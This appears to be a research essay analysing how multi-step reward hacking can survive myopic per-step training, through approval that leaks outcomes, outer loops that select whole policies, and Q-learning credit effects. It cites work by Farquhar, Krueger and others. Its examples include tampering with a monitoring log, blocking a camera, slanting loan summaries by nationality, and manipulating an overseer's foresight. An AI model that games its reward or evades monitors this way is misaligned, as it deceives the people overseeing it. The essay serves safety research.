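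Limiting an agent's horizon to M steps therefore does not rule out exploits longer than M steps. If the opening moves of an exploit also earn the most reward within M steps, the agent makes them for that reason, and may end up close enough to the payoff for the rest of the exploit to fall within its horizon. In the camera gridworld, agents with intermediate horizons blocked the camera only from starting positions where doing so took few moves. An agent whose honest route happened to pass through such a position could begin the exploit there without having aimed for it.

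Suppose an exploit needs five set-up steps, and each independently has an even chance of outscoring the honest alternative. All five will do so in one case out of 32. For twenty steps, the figure is about one in a million. Similar reasoning presumably underlies Farquhar and colleagues' view that short-sighted agents are highly unlikely to find long exploits without planning them.

But the calculation assumes that the overseer's errors are independent. An overseer who consistently prefers short answers will score every step of an exploit too highly if all the steps are short, and the odds of success are then no worse for twenty steps than for one. Filan pressed Lindner on this, because the gridworld experiments had used random noise to represent a poor overseer, whereas human mistakes have structure. Lindner agreed that random noise is fairly benign, and called it an open question whether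 overseers have systematic biases that happen to reward preparation for exploits. Lindner guessed that they do not, and that a slightly longer horizon would overcome most other biases. Lindner reasoned in part that people can correct a bias once someone points it out.

Research on raters' biases may already provide some evidence. Lindner noted that developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually optimise a single response at a time, which makes this training much like MONA. Raters are known to like flattery. If flattered users also check an assistant's later work less carefully, flattery would be a set-up step as well as a single-step exploit, even though training had rewarded it only for pleasing the rater.

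Lindner mentioned that assuming a random policy rarely finds an exploit would help to rule out accidents. Filan suggested another assumption, that each reward is the previous one plus some random variation, so the best predictor of how life will be in ten years is how it will be in nine. Lindner preferred this to the team's own ideas. It would make cases like the 91 and −91 paths very unlikely, but only by excluding the structure that makes an exploit possible. Easy tests, for example, lower the first reward and raise the second. If rewards carried over from one step to the next, there would be few set-up steps of concern.

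Developers may want a horizon longer than one step because it compensates for poor approval. A discount factor lets distant rewards count a little, whereas a fixed horizon is supposed to exclude them, but it does so fully only when it is one step long. With a longer horizon, the value of an action depends on what the agent will do next, and the agent will choose that next action using a horizon that reaches one step further.

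Take an agent whose every choice counts its own reward and the one after it. In the first step it either locks a log file that monitors its work or leaves the file open, and both earn the same. The invented rewards for the next two steps are:

| First step | Second step | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the log open | Finish the task | 1.0 | 0 |
| Leave the log open | Tamper with the log | 0.2 | 2.0 |
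| Lock the log | Finish the task | 0.5 | 0 |

If the log is open at the second step, the agent counts both remaining rewards and tampers, for a total of 2.2. At the first step, the agent counts rewards only up to the second step, so leaving the log open is worth 0.2 and locking it is worth 0.5, and the agent locks it. The reward at step 3 determines this choice even though the agent doesn't count it at the first step. If tampering earned nothing at step 3, the agent would instead finish the task for a reward of 1.0, and leaving the log open would be the better first move.

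In this case the coupling prevents the exploit. It could as easily cause one if the tempting reward at step 3 were in the branch where the log is locked and led the agent to accept less than 0.2 at step 2. Farquhar and colleagues say the effects are hard to predict, but probably more benign than those of optimising for the later rewards directly.

### Approval that carries the outcome back

Ties and accidents can occur even when the score for a step is unrelated to what the step leads to. A more systematic problem arises when the overseer's approval contains information about later reward. Suppose that approval for the tests includes a share λ (lambda) of the reward the code will later earn. Easy tests then earn 0.8 + 1.0·λ and thorough tests earn 0.9 + 0.5·λ, so easy tests score higher whenever λ exceeds 0.2. The discount factor γ had the same threshold in this example, because including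 a fifth of the next reward in the approval has the same effect as setting γ to 0.2. A developer can therefore set γ to zero and still reintroduce its effect through the overseer. If the two kinds of tests would otherwise tie, any λ above zero favours the exploit.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action, and they tested what happens when it does. In the loan environment, they replaced the monitor's score for each summary with the result of a trial run. A frozen model read the summary and accepted or rejected the loan, and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent still trained on one step at a time, and it could not develop a private code with the frozen model because training did not change that model.

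The exploit still returned quickly. The agent learned to describe applicants more or less favourably depending on their nationality, and the frozen model's decisions changed with the tone of the summary. Swapping the nationality in an application changed the decisions, as it had under ordinary training. In the causal diagrams behind the paper's theorem, an arrow now leads from the frozen model's decision to the approval for the summary. This creates a path from the summary through the decision to a utility node, so the theorem no longer rules out an incentive to control the decision.

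A follow-up measurement shows how little cooperation the exploit needs. The researchers gave the trained agents' summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its reward with the reward that each agent earned by deciding for itself:

learned decision advantage = (agent's reward − frozen model's reward) / agent's reward

Agents from per-step training had an advantage of about 50 percent over the frozen model. They wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them than the frozen model did. For agents from ordinary training, the advantage was low at first and rose to a similar level by the end. The early version of their exploit therefore worked about as well on an untrained reader, and the agents learned to decode their own summaries better than the frozen model only later. Farquhar and colleagues classify the early version as essentially a single-step exploit.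 This also makes it more plausible that such an exploit could begin by accident, because a model that habitually described some applicants more gloomily would tilt the decisions of a reader that had not been trained to look for the signal.

### Six ways of building approval

How far approval depends on outcomes is a design choice. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct it, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

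1. The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after the agent's action, and approves if the action would help. An action gains nothing from an exploit that the overseer would not carry out. This is among the safest options and the most restrictive, since the overseer must be able to complete the whole plan.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without watching what the agent then does. Judging a plan is usually easier than devising and executing one, so the agent can learn more. The paper's main language-model experiments used approval of this kind, and the researchers expect it to be the right choice in many cases.
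3. The overseer delegates the prediction to something more powerful, such as a prediction market or a research team. In the loan task, traders might notice nationality hidden in a summary and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning why. The overseer would then approve of an exploit without understanding it.
4. The overseer actually finishes the task, in a realistic simulator or in the real environment, and bases approval on the reward. This excludes exploits that the overseer would almost never complete, but an agent can still nudge the overseer into completing one unknowingly.
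5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the overseer judges the result. If the simulator is perfect, the incentives resemble those of ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least gives the agent no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates approval from the final reward exactly as ordinary reinforcement learning would. Nothing then remains of the protection.

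The loan experiment with the frozen model is an example of letting someone else finish the task. The camera gridworld was in effect another, since its approval came from an honest policy's expected reward. The method was safe in the gridworld because the honest policy pushes in one box whatever the agent has done to the camera, but it failed in the loan task because the frozen model reacted to the tone of what it read. Whether the agent's action can lead whoever finishes the task to complete the exploit is therefore a better guide to an approval method's safety than its place on the list.

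Developers can also let the agent explain its action before the overseer scores it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this compatible with MONA but warn that it makes single-step exploits more likely. A persuasive explanation could presumably also raise the score of a set-up step that would otherwise look odd.

### Learned approval in the gridworld

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, which the independent researcher Nathan Heath published in March 2026, begins to test such differences in working code. In the released data, ordinary training produced exploitation in 91.5 percent of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7 percent, compared with zero and 99.9 percent under MONA. Heath reran the value-iteration experiment but not the full neural-network training, so these percentages confirm that the released data match the published claim but are not independent evidence that the result would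 recur.

In the new part, Heath replaced perfect approval with approval from a learned overseer. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples, each made up of a time, a position and an action. One classifier estimated the probability that the episode would end in the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it would end in the exploit. The approval for an action was the first estimate minus the second. Heath varied the number of examples (512 or 2,048), the calibration method, the horizon (one step or four) and the length of training.

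None of these agents became competent or learned to exploit the camera to any great extent. The best run with a calibrated overseer used a horizon of one step, 512 examples and 1,536 training steps. It never exploited the camera, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 percent of cases and failed in the rest. Its average return was −0.363, compared with −0.50 for an agent that wanders until the episode ends.

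Heath warns against concluding much from the absence of exploits, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to exploit anything. Training lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with around a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. The classifiers may have either constrained the agent or been too weak to teach it anything.

A longer run would settle that, but the design has another limitation. One of the two classifiers learned from examples of the exploit, and the approval subtracts its estimate. The learned overseer was therefore trained to recognise the behaviour the developers wanted to prevent, whereas MONA is meant to protect against exploits the overseer does not recognise. A better test of leakage would train a single classifier to predict the total reward, with no label for exploits, and see whether agents learn to block the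 camera as the classifier's predictions improve. The arithmetic of the leaking share λ suggests that they would, once the predictions were accurate enough.

### Overseers who misjudge an imagined future

An overseer can also let outcomes affect the reward without observing them, by imagining them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this argument in 2020, and Filan put a version of it to Lindner. Suppose an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and an overseer judges each paragraph. The developers hope that no single paragraph is long enough to manipulate anyone. But to judge the opening paragraph, the overseer has to imagine how the book will turn out. If the book is heading towards propaganda in favour of AI, the overseer approves the opening because they find the imagined book convincing or notice only that it would sell. Training has then rewarded the first step of a manipulative plan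 because of the outcome the overseer imagined.

An obvious objection is that nobody imagines a book in enough detail to be manipulated by it. Ngo answered that an overseer who cannot foresee the details also cannot reward good plans that depend on them. To approve of the right nuts and bolts months before a rocket is finished, an overseer must foresee the rocket quite precisely, and Ngo thought that engineering requires more precise forecasts than persuasion does. An overseer with enough foresight to train a highly capable agent could therefore probably be manipulated just by imagining the book.

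Ngo also had a formal point. For any approval function M, there is a reward function under which ordinary reinforcement learning has the same best policy:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. In the tests-and-code example without discounting, let M be the original reward for each step. The conversion subtracts the highest reward available at the next step, so the reward becomes 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 for easy tests and 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for thorough tests. The code rewards stay at 1.0 and 0.5 because nothing follows them. The totals are 0.8 and 0.9, so an agent that optimises the whole episode now chooses thorough tests, as an agent trained on per-step reward did.

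The equivalence also holds in the other direction, so approval that accurately predicts a flawed reward brings the exploits back. Cutting off later reward therefore protects against an exploit only to the extent that M either fails to predict its payoff or penalizes the action for the exploit.

Rohin Shah, later the senior author of Farquhar and colleagues' paper, agreed with Ngo that per-step training need not produce short-sighted thinking, but still defended it. He argued that a small error in a reward for final results can make a disastrous strategy score highest. Small errors in approval are much less likely to do so, he said, because people judge the actions themselves. His example was an agent in a boat-racing game that had learned to drive in circles for points. A human judging its actions would not have approved of this. Ngo replied that an overseer who can notice bad behaviour when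 giving approval can also notice it when giving rewards.

Shah and Ngo broadly agreed that their disagreement was about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought they plausibly could as long as the overseer is more capable than the agent, for example with help from other AI systems. Ngo doubted that such judgements would be enough to train an agent capable of new strategies.

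Shah had suggested that an overseer could watch a whole episode and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Ngo objected that if the agent had fooled the overseer by the end of the episode, the overseer would approve of every action that led to that point. Farquhar and colleagues' later paper supports Ngo on this point, since its rule against using observed consequences excludes Shah's arrangement.

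Lindner accepted that a policy which manipulates the overseer's imagination could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was unlikely to find it. He said Ngo's argument starts with a model that already plans to manipulate people, whereas training makes many small changes that each have to increase reward on their own. Filan responded with a hypothetical example in which each change does. An AI that makes chemicals happens to make one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer imagines using it, foresees feeling pleasantly woozy and giving a good rating, and therefore gives a good rating now. Slightly stronger versions then earn slightly better ratings, and no step requires the AI to plan. Filan admitted that the example was unrealistic. Lindner did not object to its logic, but attributed the failure to the outcome having leaked into the approval.

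Filan argued that the danger arises when an overseer foresees the payoff of an exploit but not the means. An overseer who does not foresee the payoff will not reward preparation for it, and one who foresees both the payoff and the means will object. Lindner thought this combination of knowing the payoff but not the means was uncommon and, apart from prediction markets, could not think of convincing examples. Filan then gave the example of an AI that proposes to set up a company or a computer program to pursue a stated target. The overseer can check the target and be confident that the new system will reach it without knowing how. Lindner agreed that approving such a proposal moves the reward for the outcome to an earlier step, and said that the team had no general method for avoiding this.

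The intermediate case is probably more common than Lindner allowed. People often approve of an investment, an appointment or a contractor because they expect good results, without knowing how those results will come about. Developers who want more capable agents also have a reason to move towards the intermediate case, because better forecasts of the outcome make approval more useful for training.

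The strength of that pressure depends on how much an agent can learn from an overseer who judges plans without accurately forecasting their results. Lindner was optimistic, having often recognised good research proposals that Lindner would not have thought of. Filan proposed measuring this by training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgements of positions and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur. The experiment would show how much ability is lost by using safe approval. It would not show whether the approval is safe, because winning at Go is exactly what the designer wants, which leaves the program no gap to exploit.

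## Outer training loops that select whole policies

Developers usually train several policies, or train one under several settings, and keep whichever does best. This selection is an outer loop around the inner loop that trains each policy, and it can make later reward matter again however carefully an overseer scores each step. An outer loop needs no rule for dividing credit among the actions of an episode, because it keeps or discards the whole policy. In the tests-and-code example, a policy that writes easy tests with probability p earns an average of 1.4 + 0.4·p per episode. Per-step training lowers p, but a developer who compares policies by total reward will favour the one with the highest p.

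Krueger and colleagues, whose concern began with recommender systems, built small experiments to study this conflict. A news site might score its recommender on how accurately it predicts users' clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better, but also by changing the users, for instance by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. The researchers call it auto-induced distributional shift when a learner's own behaviour changes the inputs it later receives. Such a shift is a way of cheating in the recommender, but it can be welcome elsewhere, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it warns about.

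Setting the discount factor γ to zero looks like a remedy, because a shift can only improve later performance and the learner would ignore later rewards. The incentive to change the users would still be present, but hidden from the learner. Because a learner might ignore an incentive only through weakness or bad luck, the researchers designed "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner will almost certainly pursue any incentive its training reveals.

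### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the reinforcement-learning unit test, the agent's opponent is the agent itself one step earlier. The rewards for the current step are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
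|---|---|---|
| Defected one step earlier | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated one step earlier | 1/2 | 0 |

The agent doesn't observe its previous action. Its policy consists of a single adjustable number, which sets the probability of cooperating.

In either row, cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 1/2. In either column, having cooperated one step earlier raises it by 1. Cooperating therefore gives up some reward now for more later, much like giving up 0.1 on the tests to make another 0.5 available on the code. It isolates the set-up step, which is the part that per-step training should suppress, but it isn't quite a multi-step exploit because the payoff arrives whatever the agent does next. The names are a little confusing because a learner passes the test by defecting, as a short-sighted agent would, and fails it by cooperating.

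Take a policy that cooperates with a fixed probability q. Its past cooperation adds q to its average reward, its present cooperation subtracts q/2, and the reward function subtracts a constant 1/2:

q − q/2 − 1/2 = (q − 1)/2

A policy that always defects averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0.

A learning rule that credits single actions leaves out the first term. Defecting now earns 1/2 more than cooperating, whatever the agent did one step earlier, so a policy gradient with γ = 0 keeps lowering q. Selection between whole policies includes both terms and favours a high q. The two pressures are equally strong, because raising q by 0.1 lowers the average reward for the current action by 0.05 and raises the policy's long-run average reward by 0.05.

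Krueger and colleagues also varied the immediate reward lost by cooperating. If that loss is c instead of 1/2, the average reward is (1 − c)·q − 1/2. Crediting single actions discourages cooperation whenever c is above 0, while comparing policies encourages it whenever c is below 1. When c = 0, the inner loop favors neither action, so it does not counteract the outer loop's push toward cooperation. The same is true when a set-up step earns the same reward as the honest one.

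### How population-based training brings cooperation back

For the outer loop, Krueger and colleagues mostly used a method that Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, had introduced at DeepMind to tune training settings automatically. It works as follows:

1. Start a population of learners with different settings, such as different learning rates.
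2. Train each learner separately for a while with ordinary gradient steps.
3. Measure how well each learner performs.
4. Overwrite the weights and settings of a poor performer with those of a better one.
5. Change the settings slightly at random, and go back to training.
6. At the end, keep the best learner in the population.

The measure in the third step can differ from the quantity that the gradient steps improve. Jaderberg and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a developer can select directly for what matters, such as translation quality. In their reinforcement-learning experiments, they selected on average return over an episode. A developer who used this standard version as an outer loop around per-step training would therefore select on episode return, which per-step training leaves out.

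In the unit tests, the outer loop acted after every interval of T training steps. It replaced the worst-performing fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and then perturbed the learning rates. The researchers selected learners using only the reward at the last step of each interval, not the total reward. That reward still depends on the action before it, so policies that usually cooperate tend to score higher.

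The policy-gradient learners almost always defected without an outer loop but often cooperated once one was added, especially in large populations and at short intervals. The researchers tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which the outer loop then copies. A short interval gives the outer loop more chances to act and presumably leaves the inner loop less time to turn each cooperator back into a defector. The outer loop may have favoured low learning rates too, since a cooperator that learns slowly stays cooperative for longer.

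To test whether population-based training in particular was the cause, the researchers replaced it with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusted the policy to increase its summed reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than one. This is expected, because with T = 1 the sum includes the loss from cooperating but none of the benefit. Population-based training produced some cooperation even at an interval of one, and so did Q-learning with no outer loop, which suggests a separate cause in how learning rules assign credit.

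The other unit test uses supervised learning. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0 for both minimizes the expected loss at that step. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step and becomes perfectly predictable. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number but removes σ² from the expected loss at the next step, where σ² is the first number's usual variance. This lowers the long-run loss whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. Under ordinary gradient descent, the predictions settled near 0. With population-based training and a large population, the learners often sacrificed accuracy on the second number to make the first easier to predict.

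None of these learners could plan, since the agent in the dilemma consisted of one number and the predictor in the supervised test consisted of two. The outer loop produced behaviour whose benefits came later by copying the learners that happened to show it.

### Context swapping and a simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They train N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy at each step. When N is larger than the number of steps between outer-loop updates, no learner returns to a copy before the next update.

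In the dilemma, a learner that cooperates now leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. If a learner cooperates with probability q and the previous occupant of its environment cooperated with probability q′, the learner's average reward is

q′ − q/2 − 1/2

With swapping, a policy's cooperation only lowers its own score and raises a competitor's. Selection between policies therefore favours defection, as per-step training does. In both unit tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was small populations with short intervals, where learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

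The remedy did not work in a less artificial setting, a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article type increases that user type's interest in it. Users become more likely to return if they like what they see and less likely if they dislike it. A small neural network learns only to predict the next click.

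The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training at an interval of ten. They selected learners for accuracy and tuned no settings, so the outer loop only copied weights. With population-based training, the recommenders became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically dominated.

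Much of this shift would have happened anyway, because every recommendation in the simulation influences the users, so the evidence about the outer loop comes from comparing recommenders with equal accuracy. Above 60 percent accuracy, those from population-based training had shifted their users more than the others, but at low accuracy they had shifted them less. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. The pattern held only if the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. I take this as a demonstration that the effect can occur in policies with more than one parameter, not as an estimate of its size on a real news site.

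Context swapping had little effect on the shift in this simulation, and it hampered learning in the runs without population-based training. The method assumes that the copies of the environment stay similar, as they do in the dilemma, where they can differ only in the last action. In this simulation, each copy developed its own population of users, so a learner that had adapted to one population was swapped to a different one.

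Many language-model tasks are closer to the dilemma in this respect, because every episode starts afresh. A developer comparing candidates on the tests-and-code task could have each one write tests for another candidate. A candidate that writes easy tests would then lose 0.1 from its own score and give a rival the extra 0.5. However, each candidate would have to continue work it did not begin, and its performance on that work may be a poor guide to how well it finishes its own.

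### Where language-model development selects between policies

*Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 essay on why an AI system might come to care about more than its current episode, describes a hypothetical group of 100 AI systems that collect stamps. Gradient descent rewards each system for a single day's stamps, and every 50 days an outer loop replaces the worst 50 systems with copies of the best 50. The outer loop favours systems that collect the most stamps over all the days. According to the essay, engineers who adjust a training set-up and keep what works are running a weak version of the same process.

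A commenter objected that such a loop would produce a system that repeats whatever brought in stamps before, rather than one that works out how to maximise them. Another replied that a system able to plan would outcompete the rest, because it can adapt before selection penalises a mistake. The unit tests support the objection for very simple learners. The reply is stronger for language models, because they already have some ability to plan.

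Developers do choose between finished models, sometimes many of them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on anonymous models' answers, before releasing Llama 4. The paper describes choosing among several final candidates as very common in language-model development, because different training recipes produce models that excel at different things.

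OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o comes closer to combining short-sighted training with longer-term selection. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes reinforcement learning in which the model responds to a prompt and the company rates that response. OpenAI then tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at usage patterns as well as ratings. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful. One version stood out because users preferred its answers and it made them more likely to come back daily. Staff in charge of the chatbot's tone thought it flattered users too much. The company released it anyway and withdrew it within days.

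Whether a user comes back the next day depends on the whole conversation, and perhaps on several, so by counting return visits OpenAI selected on something that ratings of single responses don't measure. But the case doesn't show that selection created a multi-step strategy. OpenAI attributes the flattery largely to changes in training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and flattery can earn that reward within a single response. The outer loop contributed by letting a flattering candidate through despite objections from people who had talked to it.

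Tuning the training settings can lead more directly to multi-step exploits, because the discount factor γ is one of those settings. Suppose a developer tries several values of γ on the tests-and-code task and keeps the one with the highest total reward. With any value above 0.2, the agent learns to write easy tests and earns 1.8 instead of 1.4, so the developer ends up with ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues would also have ended up with ordinary training in their coding experiment if they had chosen between training methods by measured reward, because ordinary training earned more.

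Developers also filter data, commonly by having a model attempt many tasks, keeping the successful episodes, and training the model to imitate everything in them. This gives every action in an episode credit for the final result. *Iterative RandOpt*, which sorts training methods by how they search and how they learn, therefore classes this method as a policy gradient restricted to successes.

As an illustration with invented rates, suppose a policy trained on per-step reward still writes easy tests in 5 percent of its episodes. The developer keeps only the episodes in which the program passes all the tests and trains the policy to imitate them. If programs pass in 90 percent of episodes with easy tests and 30 percent of those with thorough ones, each round triples the odds of easy tests. After three rounds with no per-step training in between, the policy writes them 59 percent of the time.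 Developers who alternate per-step training with imitation of successful episodes are thus partly undoing the per-step training, and they may not think of the imitation stage as reinforcement learning.

Selection between policies can replace gradient training. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) add random noise to all the weights of a language model to make 30 slightly different copies, score each copy, and shift the original weights towards the noise that scored well, repeating the process many times. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks. On an arithmetic puzzle, the method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 10.0 to 60.5 percent, while the best reinforcement-learning run reached 32.5 percent.

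With this method, splitting the reward into steps gives no protection if each copy plays out its own episodes, because each copy is scored on its total reward, and in the dilemma the total favours cooperation. To withhold credit from set-up steps, the developer would have to score each copy on steps that start from another policy's work, which amounts to context swapping. Qiu and colleagues report less reward hacking than with reinforcement learning, and suggest that a group of perturbed models is harder to fit to a flaw in the reward than a single model is. But each of their tasks took a single response, so the experiments contain no set-up steps.

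### How much selection these choices supply

*Non-myopia stories* leaves open whether engineers' choices supply enough bits of optimisation to produce far-sighted behaviour. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so picking one of 27 variants supplies at most log₂ 27, or about 4.8 bits. The real figure is lower because scores are noisy, so developers select partly for luck. Singh and colleagues entered the same model in Chatbot Arena twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between.

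Gradient training supplies far more information than selecting whole policies. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates that policy gradient training absorbs about one bit per episode, since the only feedback is how well the episode went. By that estimate, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received about 5.3 million bits from 5.3 million episodes. Pretraining supplies even more. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 3 bits of model capacity per token of training text.

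| Process | Rough amount of information |
|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-4 on about 10¹³ tokens | 3 × 10¹³ bits |
| Policy-gradient training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 5.3 million bits |
| Choosing one of 27 finished models | 4.8 bits at most |
| One round of population-based training, as in the unit tests | 0.4 bits |

The last figure follows from the copying rule, under which learners in the top fifth get two places each in the next round, those in the bottom fifth get none, and the rest keep one each. A developer who made a hundred choices among 27 models would still supply less than a ten-thousandth of the information that the policy gradient supplied to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. By contrast, each decision to keep or drop an episode during filtering can supply up to one bit, about as much as an episode of reinforcement learning.

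So few bits could not build a long exploit from nothing. They can, however, pick out an exploit that some candidates already have. If 5 percent of trained policies write easy tests, and those policies always have the highest totals, then the best of 27 will be one of them with probability

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75

At a rate of 1 percent the probability is 24 percent, and at one in a million it is negligible. The formula treats the candidates as independent. Real variants usually share a pretrained model and most of their later training, so cases where nearly all of them have an exploit, or none do, may be more common than under independence.

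Counting the bits in a training signal has also been a poor guide to what training can do. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) begins with the puzzle of why reinforcement learning succeeds with language models when an episode of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens yields only a single score. People had argued from this that reinforcement learning could only bring out behaviour already in the pretrained model. Even if they were right, that would be little reassurance here, because an outer loop only has to bring out what the candidate policies can already do.

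A stronger reason to expect a small effect is that per-step training removes the variation an outer loop needs. If every candidate has fully learned to write thorough tests, comparing their totals won't distinguish them. Selection matters most when the inner loop stops early, or when the set-up step earns the same reward as the honest one, so per-step training leaves each candidate with the habits it started with. The loan summaries are the obvious example of such a tie, because the monitor didn't penalize a slanted tone. It would be inexpensive to train twenty agents on that task with per-step reward and keep the one with the most accurate decisions, but as far as I can tell nobody has published this experiment.

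The same selection can work against exploits if developers choose by a different measure. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) gives an example. Suppose one in ten training recipes produces an aligned model, and a test passes 90 percent of aligned models and 10 percent of misaligned ones. A developer who discards every model that fails and tries a new recipe ends up with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead trains the model to pass, and a misaligned model can easily learn to do so, the chance probably stays near 10 percent. Choosing between finished models optimizes much less strongly for passing the test than gradient descent does.

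One reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that the division isn't clean, because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of good behaviour. Repetition also weakens the method. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) warns that if developers keep revising a training set-up until its models pass, they may end up with models that behave well mainly in evaluations. It adds that release decisions can favour a model that behaves well because it wants to be deployed, if developers can't tell it from one that behaves well for better reasons.

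To guard against multi-step exploits, an outer loop has to select policies using a measure that their own earlier steps can't inflate. In the coding task, hidden tests meet this condition, but a program's pass rate on tests the policy wrote does not. Most summary scores for long tasks probably fall between the two, because an agent that works for hours produces much of the material people use to judge its work.

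## Learning rules that credit an action for its predecessor's effects

Later reward can shape a policy even when nobody selects between policies. Krueger and colleagues found that some learners with a discount factor (γ) of zero and no outer loop still learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma against their own previous action. These learners used Q-learning, which estimates what each action earns and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. At γ = 0, the estimate is just the average reward the agent received when it took that action. The agent can't see its previous action, so it keeps only two averages, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

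Defecting always earns 1/2 more at the current step, so its average ought to be higher. But the two averages may come from different circumstances. Let p be the probability that the previous action was the same as the present one. Cooperating earns 0 after a cooperation and −1 after a defection. Defecting earns 1/2 after a cooperation and −1/2 after a defection. The averages are then

cooperating: p · 0 + (1 − p) · (−1) = p − 1

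defecting: p · (−1/2) + (1 − p) · (1/2) = 1/2 − p

Cooperation has the higher average reward once p exceeds 3/4. At p = 0.9, for instance, cooperation averages −0.1 and defection −0.4. The agent then credits its current cooperation with a benefit that came from its previous action.

### Where the correlation comes from

A fixed policy can't produce this result. If a blind agent cooperates with probability q at every step, independently of its earlier choices, then the previous action was a cooperation with probability q whichever action comes next. Cooperating therefore earns q − 1 on average and defecting earns q − 1/2, so defecting earns 1/2 more for every q. An agent with q = 0.95 does repeat its previous action in about 90 percent of steps, but its rare defections nearly always follow a cooperation, so p is high for cooperation and low for defection.

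The correlation has to come from changes in the policy. Take an agent that mostly cooperates for half of its steps and mostly defects for the other half, with 5 percent of the opposite action in each period:

| | Average for cooperating | Average for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| While mostly cooperating | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| While mostly defecting | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both periods pooled | −0.095 | −0.405 |

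Defection's average reward is 1/2 higher than cooperation's within each period but 0.31 lower in the pooled figures, because nearly all the cooperations come from the good period and nearly all the defections from the bad one. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A learner that kept separate averages for the two periods would still rate defection higher.

The effect is equivalent to a discount factor. Let d be the probability that the previous action was cooperation when the present one is cooperation, minus the probability that it was cooperation when the present one is defection. If cooperating costs c now and brings b at the next step, pooled averages favour it when d · b > c, while ordinary reinforcement learning with discount factor γ favours it when γ · b > c. In the dilemma, d and γ must each exceed 1/2 for cooperation to be favoured. If the previous action matches the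 present one with the same probability p for both actions, d = 2p − 1, so p must exceed 3/4, the same threshold as before.

The tests-and-code example needs a small change before this can happen, because its agent writes tests once and code once. In the changed version, a long project has the agent do both jobs at every step, writing code for the previous step's tests and new tests for the next step. Easy tests reduce the present step's reward by 0.1 and increase the next step's by 0.5, so pooled averages favour them once d exceeds 0.2, or p exceeds 0.6. The dilemma requires a stronger correlation because its exploit loses more reward relative to what it gains.

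### The Q-learning experiment

Krueger and colleagues ran the Q-learning agent 30 times. It chose at random in a tenth of its steps and otherwise took the action with the higher average. It cooperated most of the time in 10 runs and learned to defect in the other 20. In those 20, the averages were near −0.92 for cooperating and −0.45 for defecting, which are about the values in the table for a period of steady defection.

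In the cooperative runs, both averages stayed around −0.07. By the formulas above, this means that 93 percent of cooperations followed a cooperation and 57 percent of defections followed a defection. With a fixed policy those two shares would add up to 1, but here they add up to 1.5, so the defections must have come in bunches. The shares also determine how often the agent cooperated. In a long run it switches from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back, so 0.07x = 0.43(1 − x), where x is the share of steps with cooperation. This gives x = 0.86, in line with the 80 to 90 percent in the published graphs.

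The bunches probably come from a repeating cycle. While the agent is cooperating, a random defection earns 1/2 and raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the one for cooperating, the agent starts to defect on purpose, and each defection after the first earns −1/2. The average for defecting rests on few examples, so it falls quickly, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

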